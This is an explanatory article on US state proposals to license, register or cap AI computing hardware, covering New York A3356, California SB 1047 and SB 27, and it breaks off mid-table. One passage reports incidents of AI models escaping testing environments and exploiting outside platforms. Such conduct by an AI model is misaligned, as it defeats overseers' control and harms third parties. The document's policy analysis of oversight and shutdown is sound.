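# State Licensing and Registration of AI Computing Hardware, and the Limits Set by Federal Authority

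## Computing power, chips and who may regulate them

State licensing and registration of AI computing hardware refers to existing and possible US state laws that would control or monitor the computing power used for artificial intelligence. A licence is permission that a company must get before it acts, and that the state can refuse or withdraw. Registration only requires the owner to tell the state what hardware exists and who controls it. State legislators have also proposed identity checks on the customers of computing companies, a cap on the computing power that goes to AI research, and permits for data centres. No known state bill would require individual chips to be registered. The federal government already controls exports of the same hardware, and the Constitution limits state interference with trade, speech and property, so much of the subject concerns how far states may regulate.

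### Chips, clusters and training runs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for games and other graphics. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of an AI model needs the same kind of work, multiplying large grids of numbers, which a GPU does far more efficiently than a computer's ordinary processor. NVIDIA dominates the market. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, also lists Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which do the same job with a different design. People in the field often call all of these chips GPUs, but a statute that used the word strictly would not cover the TPU or Trainium.

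One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers use fast networking to join many chips into a cluster that works on one model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. A cluster is therefore different from a data centre, since one building can hold several clusters for several customers, and one cluster can in principle span several buildings or cross a state line.

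A training run is the process by which a cluster of chips produces a model. The model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The chips feed it data such as text or images, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat. The run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. By December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could have done 23 runs of that size every month. After the main run, developers usually fine-tune the model with a shorter round of training on chosen material, then run it for users, which engineers call inference. The same chips can be used for training, fine-tuning and inference.

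Many developers rent computing time from cloud companies because building a large cluster costs so much up front (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user. A state that wants to license or register such a cluster has to decide which company must file.

### Why regulators look to hardware

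Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues base the standard case for regulating AI through chips on four properties. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning an owner can keep a user from using them. They are quantifiable because engineers can count chips and operations. Their supply is also concentrated in very few firms.

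There is good evidence that the largest sites can be detected. Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company statements to map 96 AI data centres, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. A register would matter most for those smaller sites, and for facts that satellites cannot show, such as who is renting the machines.

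The manufacture and ownership of AI chips are also concentrated in a few companies. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and they sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so 100,000 cost billions, excluding the building that houses them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This concentration favours regulation by national governments, because a state legislature can bind the owner of a building inside its borders but cannot stop a shipment from Taiwan to the state next door. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight of computing companies will push AI work towards laxer countries unless many countries adopt it, and moving from one American state to another is easier than moving abroad.

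Sastry and colleagues write that a government could use this leverage to see who is building what, steer computing power towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules against dangerous projects. A register serves the first aim, a cap on research computing the second, and a licence the third. Their paper mostly covers national and international policy, and its authors disagree about which of these measures would be wise.

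### Measuring computing power

Proposals use three measures of computing. The first is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The second is the number of operations a machine can perform per second. The third is the fraction of a company's computing capacity that goes to a given use. Some drafters instead use megawatts of electricity, because power limits how many chips a site can run.

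President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for a training run, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had passed 10^26 by the end of 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that Grok 4, a 2025 model, used about 5 × 10^26.

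A cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second needs about 101,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a yardstick. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for this kind of calculation. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which at least two of every four numbers are zero and the chip skips them. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page confirms that the speed is half as high without sparsity, or about 9.89 × 10^14 "dense" operations per second. Dividing 10^20 by this dense speed gives the number of chips.

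No cluster runs at its rated speed for long, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or roughly 4 × 10^19, operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and 10^25 in about three days.

A calculation based on electricity use gives the same answer. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.14 for cooling and other overheads, which brings the total to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. A 20-megawatt site can therefore run nearly 14,000 H100s, which need about 21 days to perform 10^25 operations.

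The H100 dates from 2022. NVIDIA says its current Rubin chip performs 4 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second, and that a 100-megawatt facility holds 40,000 of them. The same calculations for Rubin, again at 40 per cent, give the following results.

| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| Time for 100,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations | 29 days | 7 days |
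| Time for 100,000 chips to reach 10^25 operations | 3 days | 17 hours |
| Power per chip, including overheads | 1.45 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Chips at a 20-megawatt site | 13,800 | 8,000 |
| Time for that site to reach 10^25 operations | 21 days | 9 days |

A 20-megawatt site is small by current standards. The largest site by power that Epoch AI tracks is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Yet a 20-megawatt site with Rubin chips could pass the European threshold in nine days.

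A statute that sets a threshold in operations per second without naming the number format leaves that threshold open to dispute by a factor of about four. A Rubin chip does 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which are coarser and faster to process than 16-bit numbers. About 5,700 chips would therefore reach the same rating at 8 bits that takes 25,000 at 16 bits.

### Objections to regulating through hardware

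Chips are general-purpose. The five fastest supercomputers on the June 2025 ranking cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues all use GPUs, and such machines do a great deal of ordinary science. A regulator who counts chips therefore learns what their owner could do, which may differ greatly from what the owner is doing. Heim and colleagues offer a partial solution based on the billing records and basic technical data that cloud companies already hold. From these, the companies can probably tell whether a large job is training or inference and how much computing power it has used. They cannot tell what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking inside the customer's code and data. Researchers also have yet to establish how well the classification would hold up against a customer who tried to fool it.

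A harder objection is that as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so models with that capability can eventually fall below a fixed threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, puts the improvement at roughly two to six times a year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in 15 to 40 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a faster median of about ten times a year, but its individual cases range from 2 to 400, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. Even estimates that agree may not support one another. The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of about three or four times a year describe different things.

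Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. If that is right, a developer who stays under a threshold benefits less from this progress. But the evidence is partly extrapolation and covers only years before the current generation of models.

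Developers can also move work out of the training run that the law measures. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a company can fine-tune heavily, or train a new model on the outputs of an old one, which they think can reduce the computing power needed by up to a factor of ten. It can also enlarge an existing model, or let the finished model compute for longer over each answer. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing power when answering usually replaces about 100 times as much in training. They propose counting this work towards the threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would drop model thresholds and regulate the companies at the frontier instead. He points out that several thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed their ability to extra training after the main run, and that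 a threshold that covers only the leaders today will cover much smaller firms in a few years.

Neither objection rules out every use of hardware in regulation. New capabilities have tended to appear first at a few firms with very large clusters, and Ball himself values watching the frontier because it previews what many others will soon have. A hardware rule can give that early notice even if it cannot keep a capability scarce. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing power behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a threshold written into a statute will be out of date within a legislative session or two unless an agency may revise it. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodic review of such thresholds and would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing.

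### Who may regulate

A state can legislate without permission from Congress. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, most of them in Article I, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. States have a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, known as the police power. They use it to license doctors, inspect restaurants and decide where factories can be built, and a state rule about data centers would rest on the same authority.

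The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states, and courts read that power broadly enough to cover almost any business that sells across state lines. Congress may also tax, attach conditions to the money it spends, and provide for national defence. A federal licensing law for large clusters would probably fall well within these powers. However, states may generally act on a subject until Congress does.

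When state and federal law conflict, federal law prevails under Article VI of the Constitution. Its Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, treaties and valid federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land", and regulations that a federal agency issues within its authority carry the same force. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. Express preemption applies when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Field preemption applies when federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave no room for state ones. Related doctrines protect the federal government's conduct of foreign affairs and shield its own operations from state regulation. The anti-commandeering doctrine, however, forbids Congress to order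 state legislatures or officials to carry out a federal programme.

The Constitution also restricts states directly, whether or not Congress has acted. Courts have inferred from the Commerce Clause a limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, on state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily. A statute that spared local data centres and burdened their out-of-state competitors could therefore fail in court even if Congress left computing hardware entirely to the states. The First Amendment protects speech, which can include computer code and a right not to make government-dictated statements. The Fourth restricts searches, including some inspections of business premises and records. The Fifth requires compensation when the government takes private property. These three amendments bind the states through the Fourteenth, which adds its own guarantee of due process.

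## State proposals for licences, registers and customer checks

As of December 2026, no known state bill would register or license AI chips or computing clusters themselves. Two bills come closest. A New York bill, still in committee, contains a full licensing system but applies it to software. A California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined large computing clusters and would have put duties on their operators, but it did not require a licence.

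### Five forms of control

The proposals use five kinds of rule, which differ mainly in how much the state may refuse.

| Form of control | Who must act | When | What the state can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The company that wants to do something | Before it begins | Permission, which the state can also suspend or withdraw later |
| Registration | The owner or operator | When the thing exists or starts work, and when the facts change | Nothing, beyond an incomplete form |
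| Customer identity check | The seller of computing power | Before or while a customer uses a large amount | Nothing in advance, though it can inspect records and fine the seller |
| Usage report | The operator or developer | After the use, usually at fixed intervals | Nothing |
| Cap | Whoever controls the computing power | All the time | Any use above the limit, with no case-by-case decision |

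Only a licence makes a company wait for an official's decision. The wait can matter as much as the decision, because 100,000 of NVIDIA's current Rubin chips can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a week, and a 30-day review would take about four times as long. A cap requires no application, because the legislature sets the limit for everyone in advance. California's SB 27 proposes a cap on research computing.

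A register records what exists, so an entry can stay accurate for years while the work on the machines changes every day. A usage report records how the machines were used. California's AB 1577 proposes such a report, though for energy. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* says that the bill, as introduced in January 2026, would have the state energy commission set up a reporting process for data centre owners. Its author, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, has written that California does not track how many data centres exist or where they are, according to Brechner News' *California bill would require data center transparency*. A state without that information could not count its large clusters either.

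The names of these rules do not reliably describe what they do. A register works as a licence if an agency may reject a registration and the owner cannot legally switch on the machines without an accepted one. New York's bill uses "register" in roughly this way.

### What legislators have introduced

ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate* (2026) counts around 200 data centre bills in 46 states during the year's first legislative sessions, 30 of which had become law in 16 states. The main subjects were energy and water costs, tax incentives and construction moratoriums. MultiState's *State Data Center Policy 101* (2025) explains that these bills usually define a data centre by the energy it uses and only sometimes by its computing power. No bill with a clause about chips has attracted attention, but one could have gone unnoticed among so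 many.

Michigan's House Bill 5777 is the closest to a register. Representative Reggie Miller and seven co-sponsors introduced it in April 2026. MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5777* (2026) summarises it as a bill to require registration of certain large data centres, with fees, terms for construction contracts and a "financial responsibility fund". It would register buildings, and its title suggests a concern with who pays for them over their lifetime. New York's governor paused some environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres in July 2026 (Pillsbury, 2026), but those permits concern the site and its surroundings.

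Some AI licences have nothing to do with computing power. For example, Ohio's HB 628 would create a licence for independent organisations that verify whether companies have reduced the risks of their AI, according to Joseph (2026) in *States continue to focus on AI early in 2026*.

### New York's licensing act

Assembly Member Clyde Vanel introduced the New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2023) as bill A8195 in October 2023. It never left committee, according to its last status in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023). Vanel and two colleagues reintroduced the proposal in January 2025 as A3356, the New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), with the same definitions. Legilist's *A 3356* lists the new bill in the Assembly's science and technology committee, with its latest action on 7 January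 2026. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025) lists no companion bill. The bill will lapse when the two-year session closes at the end of 2026 unless both houses pass it.

The bill covers any "digital application or software, whether or not integrated with physical hardware," that performs by itself functions that traditionally needed human intelligence. Most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, whose capabilities can cause significant harm to people's liberty, finances, privacy, health or emotions, or that have significant implications for government, infrastructure or the environment. Ten categories count automatically, including software that guides vehicles, scores credit, profiles people for advertising, helps a government agency make decisions, or manages healthcare, which includes storing patient records. The definition contains no threshold for computing power,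 money or number of users, so a small clinic's record system could be high-risk. Hardware alone would not be a "system" under the bill, even a cluster of 100,000 chips.

The bill's registration rule requires anyone who develops a high-risk system in New York, even in part, to disclose its existence and function to the secretary of state "by applying for a license". This duty begins once the system is in active use anywhere in the world. A separate section forbids anyone to operate a high-risk system in New York, including one from another state, without first obtaining a licence. A New York developer that waited for active use before registering would therefore already have broken the licensing rule if its users were in New York.

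Autonomous weapons are the exception to this focus on use. Their developers would need a licence to develop them, and would have to write to the secretary before starting, giving the names and addresses of everyone involved. The secretary could then order them to stop. This is the only part of the bill that resembles a licence for training, and whether it applies depends on the software's purpose.

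The secretary of state decides applications, and an advisory council of four industry members and the heads of eleven state agencies and offices can make non-binding recommendations. The secretary may refuse an applicant on finding that the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant, or of anyone associated with it, do not command the community's confidence. New York's Banking Law applies a very similar test to companies that want to lend money. The test suits a trade in which the main danger is a dishonest owner, but it gives the secretary little basis for judging an honest company that wants to release a system nobody yet knows how to make safe. The bill does ban some systems outright, such as those that use subliminal techniques to distort behaviour harmfully.

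A licence would bring heavy continuing duties:

- an ethics and risk board of at least five outsiders, which must report every year on all possible uses of the system, likely or not
- periodic reviews of the source code by the secretary, who can make binding recommendations
- automatic logs of the system's operation, which the company must keep for ten years
- internal controls that can shut the system down indefinitely
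- the secretary's written consent before the company releases a modification or upgrade, with approval automatic if 30 business days pass without an answer or an extension.

The consent rule arguably does not cover retraining a model. The bill defines a modification as a change to the *source code* that alters how the system makes decisions. But a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and a developer can retrain the model thoroughly without changing the code.

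The general civil penalty can be as high as the violator's gain or the damage caused, whichever is greater. A false statement in an application is a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison, or both. The most severe penalties are for letting source code spread too widely for anyone to control. An employee who does so wilfully commits a felony. For financial systems and banned systems, even negligence is a class C felony, for which New York law allows up to 15 years in prison. Knowingly operating a banned system is a class D felony, one grade lower.

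### What follows from licensing software

The New York bill applies to AI systems, not hardware, so the owner of a training cluster in the state would have nothing to file. A developer could assemble the chips, train a frontier model and test it for months before the bill's ordinary licensing duties began. The state would learn about the product shortly before or after its release, but would never learn about the computing power used to train it. Regulators would therefore not get the early warning that makes regulating hardware attractive.

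For a state, a large advantage of licensing operators is that they cannot easily avoid the requirement by moving their machines. New York can require a licence from anyone who operates a system in New York, even if the chips are in Texas. A hardware licence covers only clusters inside the state, unless the legislature tries to regulate training elsewhere.

It also requires far more judgement than a test based on cluster size, which an official can check against a number in a statute. The bill provides for a hearing, with public comment, to decide whether software has "significant implications" for governance. The secretary can order the developer to stop work and close access while the review is pending.

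Two provisions might extend the bill to computing companies indirectly. The bill treats a platform that hosts software with public source code as the software's operator, so a cloud company that offers an open model could acquire an operator's duties, however few chips it used. The bill also lets the department of state write rules on the "licensure of the development" of high-risk systems. A secretary who read that power broadly might try to regulate training runs, but a rule that licensed clusters directly would be hard to reconcile with a statute about software.

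### California's cluster clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, mainly concerned AI developers, who would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training a very large model, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Section 22604 dealt with the companies that run the computing hardware. Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024.

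The section applied to anyone who "operates a computing cluster", and the bill set four conditions for what counted as a cluster. The machines had to be "transitively connected", so that if one machine links to a second and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster. They had to be connected by data centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. The cluster had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second and be usable for training AI.

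"Theoretical maximum" means the rated speed, so an operator could not escape the threshold by running its chips slowly. But the bill did not name a number format, which left open whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations, a choice that could change the result fourfold. The word "maximum" suggests 8-bit counting, which would bring smaller clusters under the definition. The definition did not require the cluster to be in California. Government machines were left out because the bill's duties fell on a "person", a term that covered individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups.

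A cluster operator would have had to apply its written procedures only when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that term meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Operators would have had trouble with both thresholds.

The bill set no period for counting operations. At 40 per cent of rated speed, a customer who rented 10,000 H100s would pass 10^26 operations after about 290 days, and it is unclear whether the operator should have treated that customer as covered from the first day. A lower threshold may also have applied, since the bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost at least $10 million.

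Whether a model meets the cost condition depends on rental prices. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, so it costs more than $100 million if an hour costs more than about $1.42. On Rubin chips the same run takes about 17 million hours and costs more than $100 million only above $5.76 an hour. If prices fell below that level, the law would no longer cover a model trained with the same number of operations. The bill also left the cost estimate to the developer, so an operator would have had to rely on its customer's figure. From 2027 a state agency was to revise the operation thresholds for models every year, but the 10^20 figure for clusters was set in the statute.

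For a customer above the line, the operator had to obtain:

- the customer's identity and its business purpose for using the cluster
- the means and source of payment, including account, card or virtual wallet details
- the email address and telephone details used to verify the customer's identity.

The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. If a customer returned for further use on that scale, the operator had to validate the information and repeat the assessment before each use. It had to log the IP addresses the customer used to access or administer the cluster, with the date and time of each access. The operator had to keep records of all these steps for seven years and provide them to the state attorney general on request.

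The bill did not require operators to act on the assessment, so one that concluded its customer was about to train a frontier model could complete the sale without telling anyone. The clause also created no register of clusters, so the attorney general would first have had to find out which operators to ask.

The operator also had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. The identity check applied only to training, but this requirement also covered running finished models. The clause did not specify who could order a shutdown or in what circumstances. Developers had a similar duty but, unlike operators, had to describe those circumstances in their safety protocols and take account of any disruption to critical infrastructure.

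Only the attorney general could sue. An operator faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. A court could also order the operator to comply. A $50,000 penalty is 0.05 per cent of a $100 million computing contract. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

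Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings, and warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Neither objection was specific to the cluster clause. *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) recalled the veto when a similar fight began in Texas. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists the bill as defunct. SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted in 2025, imposes duties on frontier developers but not on cluster operators.

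In January 2025, after California's bill had failed, Senator Barry Finegold filed the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), which repeats the California bill's definition of a computing cluster and its thresholds for covered models. In October 2025 a committee replaced it with a redraft, S.2630, which went to the Senate's Ways and Means committee, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. The redraft's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by BillTrack50.

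### The dispute over customer checks

The case for the cluster clause begins with the harms that the California Legislature listed in its findings, including AI that helps people create biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A developer that ignored the rest of the law might still need to rent a cluster, and its supplier would be the first outsider able to notice. Few suppliers operate on this scale, so the state would have few companies to supervise. A business would collect most of the required information anyway before extending credit to a customer planning to spend $100 million. Banks have long had to identify their customers, and the federal government has proposed a similar rule for foreign customers of cloud companies.

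That argument is strongest for investigations after something has gone wrong. If a dangerous model appeared and nobody admitted to training it, seven years of records from the few clusters large enough to have trained it would narrow the search quickly. The clause was weak as a means of prevention because an operator could record a suspicious answer and carry on.

A cloud provider's hardest duty is to assess what a customer intends. The billing and technical data that Heim and colleagues would use to tell training from inference exist only once the job is running, so before then the provider can rely only on what the customer says. A customer could also avoid the check by splitting the work between providers, so that none of them sees enough to trigger it. The clause had no procedure for combining the providers' records.

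A provider could also object to the shutdown duty because an intruder or a careless employee could use the same tool to cut off a customer immediately, and that customer may be running a hospital's software on the same machines. The clause did not protect the provider from a lawsuit over a mistaken shutdown. Supporters can answer that providers already suspend customers who do not pay, so the capability exists in some form. That is a fair reply for small accounts, but stopping a job across tens of thousands of chips without damaging other work is harder to engineer.

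The clause would also have treated competitors differently. It would have required identity checks only when "a customer" used the cluster, and a company that trains on its own chips has no customer. Google could have trained a frontier model on its own machines without any check under this section, while a rival renting the same capacity would have had to go through its supplier's checks. The bill's developer duties would have reduced this unfairness by covering both companies, but a state that copied only the cluster clause would leave those duties out.

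Privacy critics can point to the access logs, which record the internet address and time of every administrative login and so can show where and when particular engineers were working. The attorney general could obtain the operator's records on request, and the section did not require suspicion of wrongdoing or a court order. It did let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an individual's. Ordinary users would also have little to fear from this version because of its thresholds, since hardly any private person rents $100 million of computing power. The concern would grow if a later legislature kept the same duties but lowered the threshold, because the check would then reach universities, small companies and eventually individuals.

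### Four invented test laws

No state has proposed a true hardware licence, so the four laws below are hypothetical examples to illustrate the legal questions. Each isolates one feature that the constitutional doctrines treat differently.

All four laws define a large cluster as one rated at 10^20 or more dense 16-bit operations per second. California uses the same figure but doesn't specify the number format. The four laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. They treat local and out-of-state companies alike on their face, and none exempts federal computers or federal contractors.

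- **The in-state register.** The owner of every large cluster located in the state must register it, giving its location, operator and capacity. The state cannot refuse a complete filing. Michigan's House Bill 5777 is the closest real proposal, though it would register data centres.
- **The in-state licence.** A large cluster in the state may not train a frontier model without a state licence, which its operator must obtain before the run begins and which the state can refuse on safety grounds. No real proposal is close. New York's A3356 has the machinery of a licence, and SB 1047 had the definition of a cluster.
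- **The out-of-state rule.** A developer that sells its model in the state needs the state's licence for the training, wherever in the world that training took place. A3356 is the nearest, because it would require a licence to operate in New York a system that somebody developed elsewhere. Its ordinary licence covers the use of the system, however, and leaves the training alone.
- **The foreign-customer ban.** Clusters in the state may not sell computing power to customers from a list of foreign countries. SB 1047's identity check bears some resemblance to it, since an operator would have to find out who its customers are in order to obey the ban. But SB 1047 prohibited no sale and made no distinction by nationality.

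## California's proposal to cap research computing

Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would prohibit the largest AI developers from using more than a set percentage of their total computing power for research on building better AI. Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced it on 7 December 2026, the first day of California's 2027–28 legislative session. Developers would not need the state's permission to buy chips or start a training run.

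The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to create more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Supporters fear that this loop could soon run too fast for people to test each model before the next one arrives. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker said at the bill's press conference that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it".

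### From the governor's order to the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety in September 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the order convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and asked them how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it caused more harm. It also told agencies to speed up two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one that creates a state register of AI auditors. SB 27 would need outside reviewers like these to check companies' figures.

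California's Government Operations Agency released the resulting report on 18 November. It recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The governor's office linked the report to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

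SB 27 addresses the recommendation on self-improvement. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the new bills, says that SB 27 and its companion AB 1 carry out the report's recommendations and in some places go further. For example, the governor's summary recommends a *power* to cap self-improvement, while SB 27 would impose a cap starting on a fixed date.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it sorted models by size and cost. SB 27 uses similar tests, but Newsom's successor would decide whether to sign it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on AI legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

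### Which developers the bill covers

The bill's limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, set out the bill's terms in detail. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors, which gives their criticisms of it some extra weight. By their account, a developer must meet two conditions:

- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, counting both computing power and staff pay.
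- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

The second condition, 10^25 operations, excludes few serious developers. It is a tenth of the 10^26 threshold that Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) gives for SB 53, California's existing law on frontier developers. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million hours of H100 time, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. About 70 such runs would cost $1 billion, so the spending test mostly determines which developers the bill would cover. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

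Only research spending on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion. Lifland and colleagues worry that a company could therefore fall outside the law by shifting enough of its research to smaller models, and lose little by doing so.

The cap applies to all of a company's computing, so it would presumably include clusters in other states. Moving machines from California to Texas would then not change a developer's research share.

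### The cap and the waiting period

From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of computing power that a covered developer could use for frontier AI research and development, but it leaves the percentage blank. Such work includes training models, running experiments and running AI agents that do research.

A waiting-period rule would take effect on the same date. For a set time after last changing a frontier model's weights, a developer could not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The developer could still train and evaluate the model, sell customers access to it, and run it for safety and security work. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. It leaves the length of the wait blank too.

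Suppose the legislature set the waiting period at 90 days. A company that finished training on 1 May could sell the model the next day, but its own researchers could not use it for AI research until 30 July. If the company fine-tuned the model on 20 June, the waiting period would restart and last until 18 September. The company could probably avoid that delay by keeping one unchanged copy for its researchers and fine-tuning another.

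Lifland and colleagues think the two limits work well together because they take effect at different stages. The cap slows research immediately, whether people or AI systems are doing it. The waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research, because each new model would otherwise be used to develop its successor as soon as it was ready. They estimate that the bill might delay AI progress by about a year, but call that estimate quite optimistic.

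### Monthly reports and the Office's powers

Covered developers would publish monthly "frontier visibility reports". According to Lifland and colleagues, these would describe what each company's frontier models can do, how it divides its computing power, and what its employees say in surveys, including how much AI speeds up their work. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) lists risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers as the headings for the computing figures. Companies may object to the publication requirement as compelled speech.

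The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, would be the regulator. SB 27 would have it review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter, Focal News reports. The office now has a modest role in AI, where SB 53 requires it to publish anonymised annual summaries of serious safety incidents from 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The Office's wider powers would begin in July 2027. It could require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to risk mitigation, and could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways. Mowshowitz reads these powers as potentially including limits on the speed of progress and absolute limits on capability. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a summary of Becker's press release, the Office would have to make regulatory findings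 and consider less burdensome options before limiting computing, restricting the internal use of models or setting a minimum for safety work. A company that challenged a limit in court would probably attack those findings first.

| Provision | Start date | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research computing | 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
| Waiting period for new models | 1 April 2027 | Its length |
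| Wider powers of the Office | July 2027 | The limits, which the Office would set |
| Independent verification of reports | 1 October 2028 | The cost |

The April 2027 start date is ambitious because the legislature would need to pass the bill as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 at the earliest.

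Even April may be too late for the bill to serve its purpose. *Analyzing SB 27* reports that one of its five writers gives even odds that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, while the others expect this later in the year. If these forecasts are right, the cap would apply for a few months at most before the change it is meant to slow. The paper also raises the concern that legislators will fill in the bill's blanks with numbers too lenient to matter.

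### What a percentage cap would limit

Suppose a developer uses 60 units of computing power for research and 40 to serve customers, and the legislature caps research at 50 per cent of the total. The developer is over the limit, because research takes up 60 per cent. It can comply by cutting research by a third, to 40 units, which is half of the new total of 80. It can also comply without cutting research, by raising its computing power for customers to 60 units, which makes research half of 120.

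If *S* is the computing power the developer uses for everything except research, and *c* is the cap as a fraction of its total computing power, it can use at most *S* × *c* / (1 − *c*) for research. A stricter cap is harder to meet through growth alone.

| Cap | Research allowed if service stays at 40 units | Service needed to keep 60 units of research |
|---|---|---|
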